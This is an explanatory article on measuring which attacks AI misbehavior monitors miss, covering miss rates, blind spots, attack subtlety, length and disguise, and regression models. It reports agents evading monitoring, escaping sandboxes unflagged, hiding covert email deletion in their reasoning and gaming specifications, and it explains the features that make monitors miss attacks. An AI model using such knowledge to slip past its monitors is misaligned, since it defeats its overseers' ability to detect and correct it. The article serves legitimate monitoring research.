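# Predicting which attacks AI misbehavior monitors miss

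## Monitors, misses and blind spots

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools to run commands, edit files, search the web and send messages. Most agents today are language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, with access to such tools. Agents occasionally do something harmful that nobody asked for. Developers want to know when that happens, but they cannot read everything their agents do. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a hack by a swarm of agents. The agents left about 1,300 records of their work, often millions of tokens (word fragments) long. METR used AI for much of the reading and spent roughly $400,000 on it.

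Developers therefore use monitors. A monitor is a system, usually a language model, that reads a record of an agent's actions and scores how suspicious they are. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), one frontier agent now typically reviews another.

Any monitor will miss some attacks. In this field, an attack is a run, real or staged for a test, in which an agent does something harmful that nobody asked it to do, regardless of motive. To find out which attacks a monitor misses, researchers record features of each attack, such as its length or how obvious the harm is, and fit a statistical model, usually logistic regression, that relates those features to the misses. The results depend on counting misses correctly, which can go wrong in several ways.

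### From transcript to flag

A monitor reads a transcript, which contains the messages, the agent's actions, the results its tools returned and, where available, its written reasoning. The trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand gives much the same list for the monitor that OpenAI runs on its internal coding agents. Some monitors read only part of this. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues compared monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions and final answer, or everything. Those limited to actions and final answers did markedly worse than those that could read the reasoning. The paper also points out that either the agent or the monitor can be responsible for a miss. For example, if an agent reports faithfully what it is doing, but in French, a monitor that cannot interpret French will miss it.

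In an invented example, a user asks an agent to fix a date error in a payroll program. The agent fixes it, but in one of its forty steps it also turns off the log that records who has looked at salary data. In a staged test, the repair would be the main task and turning off the log the side task. The monitor receives the user's request, the forty steps and an instruction that explains what counts as misbehavior, but no hint of the side task. It writes a short assessment that mentions the change to the log and explains it as tidying up, and it returns a score of 35 out of 100. The developer has set the threshold for flagging a transcript at 60, so the monitor misses the attack. With a threshold of 30, the same score would have been high enough to flag it.

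Real monitors work in much this way. The monitor in *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for catching agents that game their tests instead of doing the task, returns its reasoning and a number from 0 to 100 for the probability that the user would want a flag. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead asked monitors only whether there was misbehavior, without a score, so the developer has no threshold to adjust.

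A transcript that a monitor flags may never reach a human reviewer, because later filters can discard it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers: probes that read signals inside the agent's own network, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation, and then human response. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* criticises Anthropic for publishing how often its monitors flag staged attacks but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer. Misbehavior can also go undetected because no monitor was running. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) separates coverage (whether monitors run in every internal deployment) from capability (whether a monitor would detect the misbehavior if it occurred). In what follows, a miss is a failure of capability, meaning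 the monitor had the transcript and did not flag it.

### Four outcomes and two rates

A run is either an attack or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or does not.

| | Monitor flags the run | Monitor does not flag the run |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Catch (true positive, TP) | Miss (false negative, FN) |
| Harmless run | False alarm (false positive, FP) | Correct pass (true negative, TN) |

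Two rates summarise the table, and Yang and colleagues define them in the standard way:

miss rate = FN / (TP + FN)

false alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)

The miss rate is the share of attacks a monitor fails to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless runs it flags, so neither can be calculated from the other. A miss rate means little on its own, because a monitor that flags every transcript has a miss rate of zero and is useless. Guan and colleagues therefore multiply the share of attacks caught by the share of harmless runs passed. A monitor that flags every transcript scores 0, one that flags half of them at random scores 0.25, and one that catches 99% of attacks and passes 99% of harmless runs scores about 0.98.

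Indiscriminate flagging happens in practice. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to question other models and uncover hidden bad behavior. When they rewarded it just for finding something, it learned to manufacture alarming findings, and they had to mix in harmless targets to keep false alarms low. Yang and colleagues gave a small model further training on examples of flattery and biased answers. It then missed little misbehavior in almost every category, but it also flagged between 64% and 93% of the harmless material.

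Across the 22 off-the-shelf monitors compared, those with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates (a correlation of −0.54). A monitor can therefore rank well by miss rate partly because it flags more readily. This explains only part of the ranking, because a correlation of that size accounts for less than a third of the variation, and some monitors did worse than others on both measures.

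The remedy is to fix the false alarm rate first and then compare miss rates. Suppose the developer has the monitor score 1,000 harmless runs and will accept false alarms on 2% of them. The developer sets the threshold at the twenty-first highest score, so that twenty runs score above it. (Language models tend to return round numbers, so many runs may tie on one score and an exact 2% may be impossible.) The developer then applies the same threshold to the attacks and counts how many score at or below it. Any other monitor gets its own threshold, set to give the same 2% false alarm rate. Because the threshold depends on a few high-scoring harmless runs, it is noisy when the sample is small. The harmless runs should also resemble the agent's ordinary work. A threshold set on short, simple jobs will produce more false alarms than planned once the agent takes on messy ones.

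The tolerable false alarm rate depends mostly on how rare misbehavior is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, or about 170 sessions. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate would raise about 420 false alarms on the other sessions, more than two for every real case even if it caught them all. At 0.5%, it would raise about 40. If reviewers can only handle the workload at a 0.5% false alarm rate, a developer learns little from a miss rate measured at 5%, because the higher threshold needed to reach 0.5% will let more attacks through.

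### Counting only the attacks that took place

Staged tests can also overstate how often monitors miss attacks. In these tests, a researcher instructs an agent to carry out a side task, but agents often refuse or try and fail. The transcript of a refusal contains no harm, so a good monitor doesn't flag it. A researcher who labels every such run an "attack" will count that correct decision as a miss.

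Counting runs in which the agent did no harm as misses can make a monitor look much worse than it is. Suppose a researcher instructs an agent to do harm in 100 runs. The agent does harm in 60 of them, and the monitor flags 54 of those 60 and none of the others. The miss rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%. Counting all 46 unflagged runs as misses, out of 100, would give 46%.

Refusals can also push a figure the other way. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which AISI had models try to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of its runs, and AISI excluded those runs. In 45% of the remaining attempts, the model escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm,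 compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Counting the refusals would have lowered the 45% to about 16% and removed most of the contrast with the earlier models.

The 45% is a share of all attempts, including those that failed to get out, so it isn't a miss rate as defined above either. If 60% of the attempts had succeeded (an invented figure), the monitor would have missed three quarters of the successful ones. Developers have good reason to want alarms for failed attempts too, but those attempts need a separate count.

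Someone has to establish, without relying on the monitor, whether the harm occurred. This is easy in some evaluations. For example, Guan and colleagues include coding tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, so if the program passes its tests, the agent must have tampered with something. They also drop an evaluation from a comparison when one of the models misbehaved in it too rarely to support a conclusion.

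Misses can seldom be counted in real traffic, because a missed attack sits unflagged among thousands of harmless runs. OpenAI has acknowledged that it cannot yet measure its miss rate on open-ended real traffic with confidence, according to IT Brief UK. OpenAI does report that its monitor flagged every case that employees had flagged independently, but GovAI observes that outsiders can learn little from this if employees notice only the obvious cases. Nearly all published miss rates therefore come from staged attacks, and the rates depend heavily on who or what produced the attacks. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the method that generated them.

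### Blind spots

An average miss rate can leave out a lot of information. For example, suppose two hypothetical monitors are tested on the same 200 successful attacks at the same false alarm rate, and 30 of those attacks share some feature.

| | Attacks | Missed by monitor A | Missed by monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the feature | 30 | 15 (50%) | 3 (10%) |
| Without the feature | 170 | 5 (3%) | 17 (10%) |
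| All | 200 | 20 (10%) | 20 (10%) |

Both monitors miss 10% of the attacks, but only monitor A has a blind spot, which is a combination of attack features (here just one) for which the miss rate is much higher than average. Its developer can look at 15 similar failures and perhaps fix them together. Like monitor B, a monitor that missed half of the attacks of every kind would have no blind spot. It would be a weak monitor, and its developer would have to replace it or accept more false alarms.

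The two monitors also carry different risks. If half of all future attacks had the feature, monitor A would miss about 26% of all attacks, and if none did, it would miss about 3%. Monitor B would miss 10% in both cases. For a monitor with a blind spot, the average miss rate depends as much on the mix of attacks in the test as on the monitor itself.

Yang and colleagues further trained a small monitor model on examples of insecure code. Its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of only 3%. But the same monitor missed 86% of code that games the specification, meaning code that exploits a loophole in the task rather than solving it. Testing on insecure code alone would not have revealed this weakness, and the monitor would have looked close to perfect.

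Chance can also produce what looks like a blind spot, especially in a small group of attacks. If a monitor's true miss rate is 10% for every kind of attack, it is very unlikely to miss 15 in a group of 30, where about three misses are expected. But about one in twenty groups of four attacks will have two or more misses, and a researcher who sorts attacks by many features at once creates many small groups.

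### What a model of misses is for

A statistical model of misses takes the features of an attack and returns the probability that the monitor will miss it. People use such models to forecast misses, explain them, and choose what to test next. A model can serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

In a good forecast, about 30% of the attacks given a 30% chance of a miss should turn out to be misses, including among attacks that weren't used to fit the model. Why a feature correlates with misses doesn't matter for the forecast. Suppose monitor A misses long attacks more often, but all the long attacks came from one author, who also disguised the harm better than anyone else. Length will still predict misses as long as the long attacks keep coming from that author.

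The monitor misses more of the long attacks because of their disguise, not their length. Disguise affects both an attack's length and whether the monitor misses it, which creates a misleading association between the two. Statisticians call this confounding. The monitor would not miss the same attack more often in a longer transcript, so a developer who cut long transcripts into pieces would not fix the problem. Testing whether length causes misses requires comparing attacks that differ in length but not in disguise.

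A model used to choose further tests can be wrong at first, because the new results will correct it, but it must show where its predictions are uncertain. Suppose only four of the 200 attacks were both short and heavily disguised, and the monitor missed one of them. The observed miss rate of 25% is nearly useless as a forecast, since one miss in four is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 70%. But the developer would learn far more from testing twenty more attacks of that kind than from testing twenty more of a kind already tested a hundred times.

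## How the features of an attack are defined and measured

A researcher who wants to test more attacks that are "short and heavily disguised" first has to define both terms. With the same set of attacks, a researcher can find that monitors miss long attacks more often or less often than short ones, depending on how length is defined. A careless definition of subtlety can guarantee a result regardless of the data.

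### Subtlety

An attack is subtler when the visible trace of the harmful act is smaller or looks more ordinary. In the invented payroll example, the agent turned off an access log in one of its forty steps. The attack is subtle if this took only one changed setting in a file the agent was already editing. Deleting the salary database would have been less subtle, because it would have left a large trace that was out of place in a job about dates.

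An attack's subtlety should be defined independently of whether monitors catch it. If subtle attacks were defined as those that monitors tend to miss, "monitors miss subtle attacks" would be true by definition, and no experiment could contradict it. The feature would also be useless for forecasting, because nobody could tell how subtle a new attack was until they had run a monitor on it.

*StepShield*, a benchmark of coding agents by Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), labels its categories of attack in two ways, one independent of the monitor's results and one based on them. It first lists six categories of harm in order of "increasing subtlety", starting with sending out sensitive data and gaining unauthorised permissions. It later labels the same categories easy, medium or hard by how promptly its best monitor raised the alarm, measured as the share of detected attacks that the monitor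 flagged within three steps of the start of the harm. The two orders disagree. The two categories listed as least subtle turned out hardest, at 78% and 72%, while the monitor scored 100% on three of the other four. The exact ranking is uncertain because there are only about 18 attacks per category. Even so, the subtlety order can be tested against the monitor's results, whereas the difficulty labels were derived from those results, so using them as an explanation would be circular.

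A definition can also be partly circular. Yang and colleagues order their three categories of misbehavior as both increasingly implicit and increasingly difficult to audit. A reader can judge from the transcript how implicit a behavior is, but how difficult it is to audit depends on the auditor. A ranking that combines the two therefore includes part of what it would be used to predict.

The remedy is to have someone rate each attack without knowing the monitor's verdict or score. The rater should know what the harm was and which steps carried it out. A rater who has to find the harm first is doing the monitor's job, and will tend to call an attack subtle because they nearly overlooked it. The questions should be about the transcript: how much of it does the harmful act take up, and would the same action look normal in a harmless run of this task? Asking how likely a monitor is to notice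 would only collect the rater's guess at the result. (Harm that leaves no trace in the transcript at all needs a separate label, because there is nothing to rate.)

If the rater is a language model, it should not be the same model as the monitor. A model that fails to recognize why a setting matters will rate a change to that setting as ordinary and, as a monitor, will let the change through. The ratings would then predict the misses partly because the same model produced both.

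### Length

The length of an attack can be measured in several ways. One is the time a person would need for the task, which doesn't depend on the agent's run. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional work such as law and consulting, experts estimated how long each task would take an industry professional. A staged attack has two such times, one for the main task and one for the side task.

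A transcript's length in tokens measures how much text there is to read, which can have little to do with how hard the task was. *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool for analysing long agent runs, describes one run in which sub-agents used most of the tokens to write and review a manuscript. The number of steps doesn't depend on how wordy each step is. The runs in *ScopeJudge* (2026), a test of monitors for security agents, have between 6 and 170 tool calls, with a median of 38.5. Experts labelled each call as inside or outside the agent's permitted scope, so a researcher can also count the harmful steps in each run.

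Finally, attacks differ in where the harm occurs in the run. Felicia and colleagues mark the step at which the agent first departs from its task. In *StepSafe* (2026), a language model marks three points in each unsafe run: the first observable signal, the boundary at which a monitor should stop the agent, and the last action that a monitor could still prevent. These points can be far apart, so a dataset that records "where the harm falls" has to specify which point it records.

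A definition of where the harm starts has to specify whether position is a step number or a fraction of the run. Felicia and colleagues generated runs of 3 to 20 steps and placed the start of the harm at random between the second step and the second-to-last. Harm can therefore start at step 15 only in runs of at least 16 steps, so late starts, counted in steps, occur only in long runs. Measuring position as a fraction of the run removes most of this link between position and run length.

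These measures can point in opposite directions, as in two invented runs:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Find the cause of a rare rounding error | Rename a field in 120 files |
| Time a person would need | 6 hours | 10 minutes |
| Transcript length | 9,000 tokens | 300,000 tokens |
| Steps | 12 | 130 |
| Harmful steps | 4 | 1 |
| Start of the harm | Step 3 (25% of the way through) | Step 117 (90%) |

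In run A, the agent found the cause of a rounding error almost at once, though a person would need most of a day. In run B, the agent renamed a field by opening and editing every file separately, though a person would use one search-and-replace command. Run A is the longer attack by human time and harmful steps, while run B is longer by tokens and total steps. If a monitor caught A and missed B, and this pattern held across many attacks, it would be true that monitors miss longer attacks if length were measured in tokens, but not if it were measured in human time.

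Researchers can sometimes vary one kind of length alone. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) used transcripts of 2 to 64 turns and always put the information the monitor needed at the midpoint. This kept the information's relative position fixed, but longer transcripts still had more turns before and after it.

Times and token counts vary so widely that it often makes sense to use their logarithms, which make each doubling count the same. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) cites evidence that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs to do it. On that scale, going from 5 to 10 minutes adds as much difficulty as going from 5 to 10 hours.

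### Disguise

Obfuscation is the deliberate disguise of an agent's actions, its reasoning or both. An agent can disguise its actions through methods such as misleading names, false comments and code that is needlessly hard to read. It can disguise its reasoning by leaving out the harmful act or giving an innocent purpose for it. In an example from *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), an agent used a tool call to set up the covert deletion of emails, while its written reasoning discussed only the main task.

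A rater can record whether the agent's written reasoning mentions the harmful act, omits it or misdescribes it. An omission doesn't prove that the agent intended to hide the act, because written reasoning is often incomplete in harmless runs too. In a staged test, the researcher also knows whether the agent was instructed to hide the act, and can record that separately. If the transcript contains no reasoning, the entry should be "not available" rather than "no disguise", which would imply that the agent had been open about its plans.

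Disguise and subtlety are different features, and all four combinations are possible. The examples are again invented.

| | Undisguised | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | One changed setting turns off the log, and the agent lists the change in its summary | The same change, with a comment that gives a false reason |
| Conspicuous | The agent deletes the salary database and reports that it did so | The agent adds a large block of scrambled code to a simple date fix |

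The one-line change is subtle even when the agent hides nothing. Scrambling the code hides what the code does but makes it more obvious that something is there.

Subtlety and disguise overlap, since a good disguise makes a trace look more ordinary. Raters can rate them separately by judging subtlety only from the size of the action and how well it fits the task, ignoring any comments and explanations. They can then judge disguise by whether the names, comments and reasoning match what the action does.

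### Before the run, after the run, and the monitor

Some features are set before the agent starts: the time a person would need, the kind of harm, the tools available and any instruction to hide. The number of tokens and steps, position, subtlety and disguise can be measured only once there is a transcript. Other features belong to the monitor's set-up, such as which model it is, whether it can read the agent's reasoning and how much of the history it sees. Felicia and colleagues ran one monitor on the current step alone, with three or five preceding steps, and with all preceding steps.

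The same attack can appear in a dataset several times, with the same features but a different set-up each time. The set-up also affects how to interpret length. A monitor given only the five preceding steps reads about as much text at step 200 as at step 20, so the dataset should have a separate column for the amount of text the monitor read.

A forecast of whether monitors will miss an attack can use only features that are known before the attack is run. A researcher explaining misses can also use features of the transcript, but these are often consequences of earlier features. Suppose an instruction to hide makes agents write less revealing reasoning, which causes monitors to miss more attacks. If the researcher compares only attacks with equally revealing reasoning, the instruction will appear to have little effect, even though it caused the extra misses.

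### Scales, raters and agreement

Software can count the tokens and steps in an attack, but raters have to judge its subtlety and disguise, and they need a scale to do so. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues developed scales for rating what a question demands of an AI system, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of law and medicine. Each scale runs from 0 to 5+, and each level has a description and three example questions. Researchers could write similar scales for subtlety, with example attacks for each level.

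Zhou and colleagues also tried to space the levels evenly, using the rule of thumb that each level up should cut the share of people who could answer the question by a factor of ten. A subtlety scale has no obvious rule of this kind. A model with a single slope for subtlety therefore gives the step from 1 to 2 the same effect as the step from 3 to 4, without much justification.

To check whether people could apply the scales consistently, five of the authors rated 900 items, 50 for each of 18 scales, with three people rating each item. They then discussed the large disagreements and settled on a consensus. Some disagreements came from misread terms, cultural differences or questions beyond a rater's expertise. In a few cases the raters could no longer explain their own scores, which the authors suspect were due to tiredness.

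Their measure of agreement, r_WG, compares the spread of the ratings for an item with the spread that random ratings would have:

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings) / (variance of random ratings)

On a six-level scale, random ratings have a variance of about 2.9. Three raters who give 2, 3 and 3 have a variance of 0.33, so r_WG is about 0.89. The human raters averaged 0.83 before their discussion, and the language model GPT-4o averaged 0.86 against the human consensus. This agreement was considered high enough for GPT-4o to rate all 16,108 questions on all 18 scales, which would have taken people thousands of hours. One weakness of r_WG is that raters who all answer 3 to every item get a perfect 1 without telling any items apart. Including at least three items from every level reduced this risk.

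For yes-or-no labels, the simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters agree, but this can mislead when one answer is rare. Suppose two raters each mark 5% of attacks as disguised, entirely at random. They will agree on about 90.5% of attacks, nearly always because both said "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

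The random raters get a kappa of 0. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports almost the same raw agreement, 90.44%, between two sets of labels on AI outputs. Its kappa is 0.808, because the two sets would have agreed by chance on only about half of the items.

Felicia and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 for agreement on the step where the harm starts. That suggests raters can locate harm fairly reliably, but the raters also wrote the paper, and the model that generated the runs had instructions to start the harm at a particular step. Agreement may be lower when harm develops gradually. High agreement can also come from leaving out difficult cases. Yang and colleagues labelled a response as gaming the specification only if two experts both thought so, which may have removed some of the subtlest examples.

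Agreement between repeated ratings doesn't show that they are right, either, because a language model may give the same attack almost the same wrong rating each time.

### What rating errors do to the results

Random errors in the ratings usually make a feature look less important than it is. Suppose a hypothetical monitor misses 40% of 100 subtle attacks and 10% of 100 conspicuous ones, and raters mislabel 20% of each group at random. The attacks labelled subtle are then 80 subtle ones with 32 misses and 20 conspicuous ones with 2 misses, for a miss rate of 34%. The attacks labelled conspicuous are 80 conspicuous ones with 8 misses and 20 subtle ones with 8 misses, for a miss rate of 16%. The measured difference is 18 percentage points instead of the true 30, because each labelled group contains some attacks that belong in the other.

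For ratings on a numerical scale, ordinary linear regression with one feature has a simple formula:

expected slope = true slope × V(true) / (V(true) + V(error))

V(true) is the variance of the attacks' true subtlety, and V(error) is the variance of the raters' mistakes. If errors make up 40% of the total variance, the slope shrinks to 60% of its true size. Logistic regression behaves similarly, but the formula is only approximate there. Collecting more attacks doesn't fix this, because it only makes the estimate more precise around the wrong value. Averaging the ratings of three raters whose mistakes are independent cuts the error variance to a third and brings the slope back to about 82% of its true size. Asking one language model three times helps much less, because it will tend to repeat its mistakes.

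Comparisons between features are unfair when some are measured with more error than others. A subtlety rating has a lot of error and a token count has almost none, so length can look more important than subtlety merely because it is measured more accurately. If subtle attacks also tend to be short, some of the effect of subtlety will show up as an effect of length.

Random errors in rating how subtle attacks are tend to shrink the estimated effect of subtlety on whether the monitor misses an attack. But raters who know which attacks the monitor missed may rate those as subtler, which exaggerates the effect.

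### Predicting success from rated features

Zhou and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) then tested whether their ratings could predict language models' success on the questions. They gave the questions, from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, to 15 models. For each model they trained a predictor that used only the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They compared this predictor with one built on word embeddings (numerical summaries of the words in the question) and with a language model they trained on the full text of the questions.

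The table gives each predictor's average AUROC, which is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen success as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained on the text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

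The ratings did better than the trained language model on new material, but not on familiar tasks. This is encouraging for work on monitors, because the attacks that matter most may be unlike those in the test. But Zhou and colleagues predicted whether models answer questions correctly, and their study does not show that a rating of subtlety would work equally well on new attacks.

GPT-4o rated the questions and was also one of the 15 models studied. A study of monitors should avoid this overlap between rater and subject. GPT-4o was the easiest model to predict on familiar tasks, but the overlap is probably not the main reason, because GPT-4o was also the easiest to predict for the two methods that didn't use its ratings.

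One of the 18 scales, called volume, rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need to complete the task. Zhou and colleagues separate it from reasoning because ten simple additions are more likely to contain a mistake than one, but require no harder arithmetic. The hypothetical job of renaming a field in 120 files has high volume for an agent that edits each file separately.

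Ge and colleagues extended the approach to coding agents. A language model rated each task on 15 features, using the problem statement, the reference solution, the tests and the surrounding code, but not any agent's attempts. On new tasks from four benchmarks, predictors based on these ratings reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.84, compared with 0.66 to 0.73 for assuming that each agent would succeed at its usual rate. On two benchmarks left out of the training data, they reached 0.70 and 0.74. Ratings based on the problem statement alone predicted success less well, so raters of attacks should probably see the files and tests that the agent worked with as well as the user's request. Ge and colleagues note that their results are predictive and can't show that a feature makes a task difficult. To test that, they suggest building tasks that differ in only one respect.

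These scales all assume that more of a demand makes success less likely. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, dropped that assumption to study tendencies such as risk aversion, where too much and too little can both cause failure. They used scales from −3 to +3 and had a language model rate, for each task, the range of a tendency within which a system would do well. Tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on held-out tasks. Disguise might need similar treatment. If monitors easily catch both undisguised and very heavily disguised attacks but mostly miss those in between, fitting a single slope for disguise could show no effect.

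## Logistic regression of misses on attack features

Researchers usually estimate the slope for disguise, or for any other feature, with logistic regression, which uses every attack to fit one equation. They could instead group attacks by their features and compare miss rates, but the groups become too small after two or three features.

### Odds, logits and coefficients

If p is the probability that the monitor misses an attack, the model is:

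logit(p) = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + …

Each x is a feature of the attack and each b is a coefficient. The odds of a miss are p / (1 − p), so a 20% chance of a miss means odds of 0.25, or one miss for every four catches. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, while the sum on the right can take any value. The logit can take any value too, so every sum corresponds to a valid probability:

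p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + …))

Software normally estimates the coefficients by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed misses and catches most probable.

Suppose a researcher fits the model to a large set of attacks and gets this invented result:

logit(p) = −4 + 1.0 × subtlety + 0.3 × log2(thousands of tokens) − 1.2 × visible reasoning

Subtlety runs from 0 (crude) to 3, and visible reasoning is 1 if the monitor can read the agent's reasoning and 0 if it can't. For a crude attack of 8,000 tokens with visible reasoning, the sum is −4 + 0 + 0.9 − 1.2 = −4.3, which gives a miss probability of 1.3%. For the subtlest attack at 64,000 tokens, the sum is 0.8 with the reasoning hidden, which gives a miss probability of 69%, and −0.4 with it visible, which gives 40%.

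Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives the odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of a miss change when that feature rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. Here each level of subtlety multiplies the odds by about 2.7, each doubling of length by 1.35, and visible reasoning by 0.30. The same odds ratio can mean very different changes in probability:

| Attack | Miss probability, reasoning hidden | Miss probability, reasoning visible | Difference |
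|---|---|---|---|
| Subtlety 0, 8,000 tokens | 4.3% | 1.3% | 3 points |
| Subtlety 2, 16,000 tokens | 31% | 12% | 19 points |
| Subtlety 3, 64,000 tokens | 69% | 40% | 29 points |

Visible reasoning cuts misses by roughly 70% for the crude attack but by only 42% for the subtlest one. An odds ratio is close to a ratio of probabilities only when misses are rare, so a developer deciding whether to give a monitor access to reasoning should look at predicted miss rates for the attacks that matter as well as the odds ratio.

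The model above gives length the same odds ratio for every attack. If length matters more for subtle attacks, the researcher can add an interaction, a coefficient for the product of length and subtlety. With an interaction of 0.2, each doubling of length would multiply the odds by 1.35 for a crude attack and by about 2.5 for the subtlest. Interactions are much harder to estimate than single slopes because estimating them requires enough attacks with each combination of features.

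### Probability-of-detection curves

Engineers who inspect metal parts for cracks have used the same model for decades. They make test pieces with cracks of known size, record whether an inspection finds each one, and regress the hits and misses on size. This gives a probability-of-detection curve, usually S-shaped, that rises from near 0 for tiny cracks to near 1 for large ones. *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023), published by the standards organisation ASTM, describes the current method. Engineers model the probability of a hit instead of a miss, which only reverses the signs of the coefficients.

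Engineers use the curve to describe an inspection by the size of crack it can find. In the running example of *Influence of Sample Size and Other Factors on Hit/Miss Probability of Detection* (Annis and Gandossi, 2012), the logit of the probability of detection is −6.9 + 34.5 × size, so an inspection finds half of all cracks of size 0.2 and 90% of those of size 0.264. Because these sizes are estimated from a sample, engineers also report an upper 95% confidence limit on the size that they can find 90% of the time. This limit was 0.314 with 60 cracks in the test and 0.288 with 180, so tripling the number of cracks halved the margin of error.

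A monitor's results can take the same form. In the invented model above, the monitor catches at least 90% of 8,000-token attacks with visible reasoning up to a subtlety of 2.1. For 64,000-token attacks with hidden reasoning, it reaches 90% only for the least subtle ones. These limits are easier to act on than a list of coefficients, although a subtlety rating is a judgement rather than a measurement like crack size.

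Annis and Gandossi support a rule of thumb that a hit/miss curve needs at least 60 cracks. With fewer, the fitting procedure may fail or produce a curve that slopes the wrong way. This minimum is for a single feature, crack size, and a model with five features needs more. The sizes of the cracks also matter, since finding a huge crack reveals almost nothing about the inspection. The confidence limits were narrowest when the chance of detection ranged from about 3% for the smallest crack to 97% for the largest.

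If something blocked a crack from view, the ASTM inspection standard requires the analyst to remove that crack from the data and document why. Monitors have a similar problem with transcripts that are too long for them to read. In an early test of monitors on agents with side tasks, METR gave such transcripts a suspicion score of 0, which affected 23% of runs for the oldest monitor, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a regression on those data, length would appear to cause misses, but part of the effect would come from transcripts the monitor never processed. It is better to record "could not read" as a separate outcome. If these runs are dropped instead, the remaining runs are shorter and, METR suspects, easier to monitor.

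### Flags and scores

Most monitors return a score, but a regression on misses uses only whether that score was above the threshold. In one of METR's runs, the monitor gave a score of 0.03, with a threshold of 0.12. In a few others, a monitor based on GPT-5 gave scores just below its threshold. All of these count equally as misses, although a slightly lower threshold would have caught only the second kind.

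Recording only hits and misses loses information. Annis and Gandossi cite a US military handbook that recommends at least 60 test pieces for hit/miss data but only 40 when the inspection records signal strength. ASTM's companion standard for signal strengths, *E3023* (2021), uses a decision threshold to separate hits from misses. The analyst first models how the signal depends on flaw size, then calculates how often it will exceed the threshold.

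The same approach works for monitors. Suppose a monitor's scores for one kind of attack are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 70 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A threshold of 60 then misses about 25% of these attacks, and a threshold of 80 misses about 75%. A model of the scores gives the miss rate at any threshold, while a regression on misses must be refitted whenever the threshold changes.

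Language models' scores are often round numbers with many ties, which ordinary linear regression handles badly. An ordinal regression treats the scores as ordered categories and makes no assumption about the distance between 80 and 90. A model of scores can also fit well on average but badly near the threshold, where a small error changes many verdicts. The researcher should therefore compare the model's predicted miss rates with the actual ones.

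### Lower scores or weaker discrimination

A feature can raise the miss rate in two ways. It may lower the monitor's scores for all transcripts, harmless ones included, or it may make attacks look more like harmless runs. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, distinguishes the two with a pair of measures:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

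The function z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the typical attack and the typical harmless run, in units of the spread of scores. The criterion, c, shows how reluctant the monitor is to flag anything. In this invented example, two monitors perform identically on short transcripts and have the same miss rate on long ones:

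| | Miss rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both monitors, short transcripts | 10% | 5% | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Monitor C, long transcripts | 22% | 1.6% | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Monitor D, long transcripts | 22% | 5% | 2.4 | 0.4 |

Monitor C gives lower scores to all long transcripts, whether or not they contain an attack. Its developer can set a lower threshold for long transcripts and return to a 10% miss rate with 5% false alarms. Monitor D has more trouble telling long attacks from long harmless runs. Lowering its threshold enough to restore the 10% miss rate would produce false alarms on about 13% of long harmless runs, so the developer needs a better monitor or a different way of presenting long transcripts to Monitor D.

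A regression fitted only to attacks gives the same answer for both monitors, because their miss rates are the same. To tell them apart, the data must include harmless transcripts, and the outcome must be whether the monitor flagged the run:

z(P(flag)) = a0 + a1 × attack + a2 × long + a3 × attack × long

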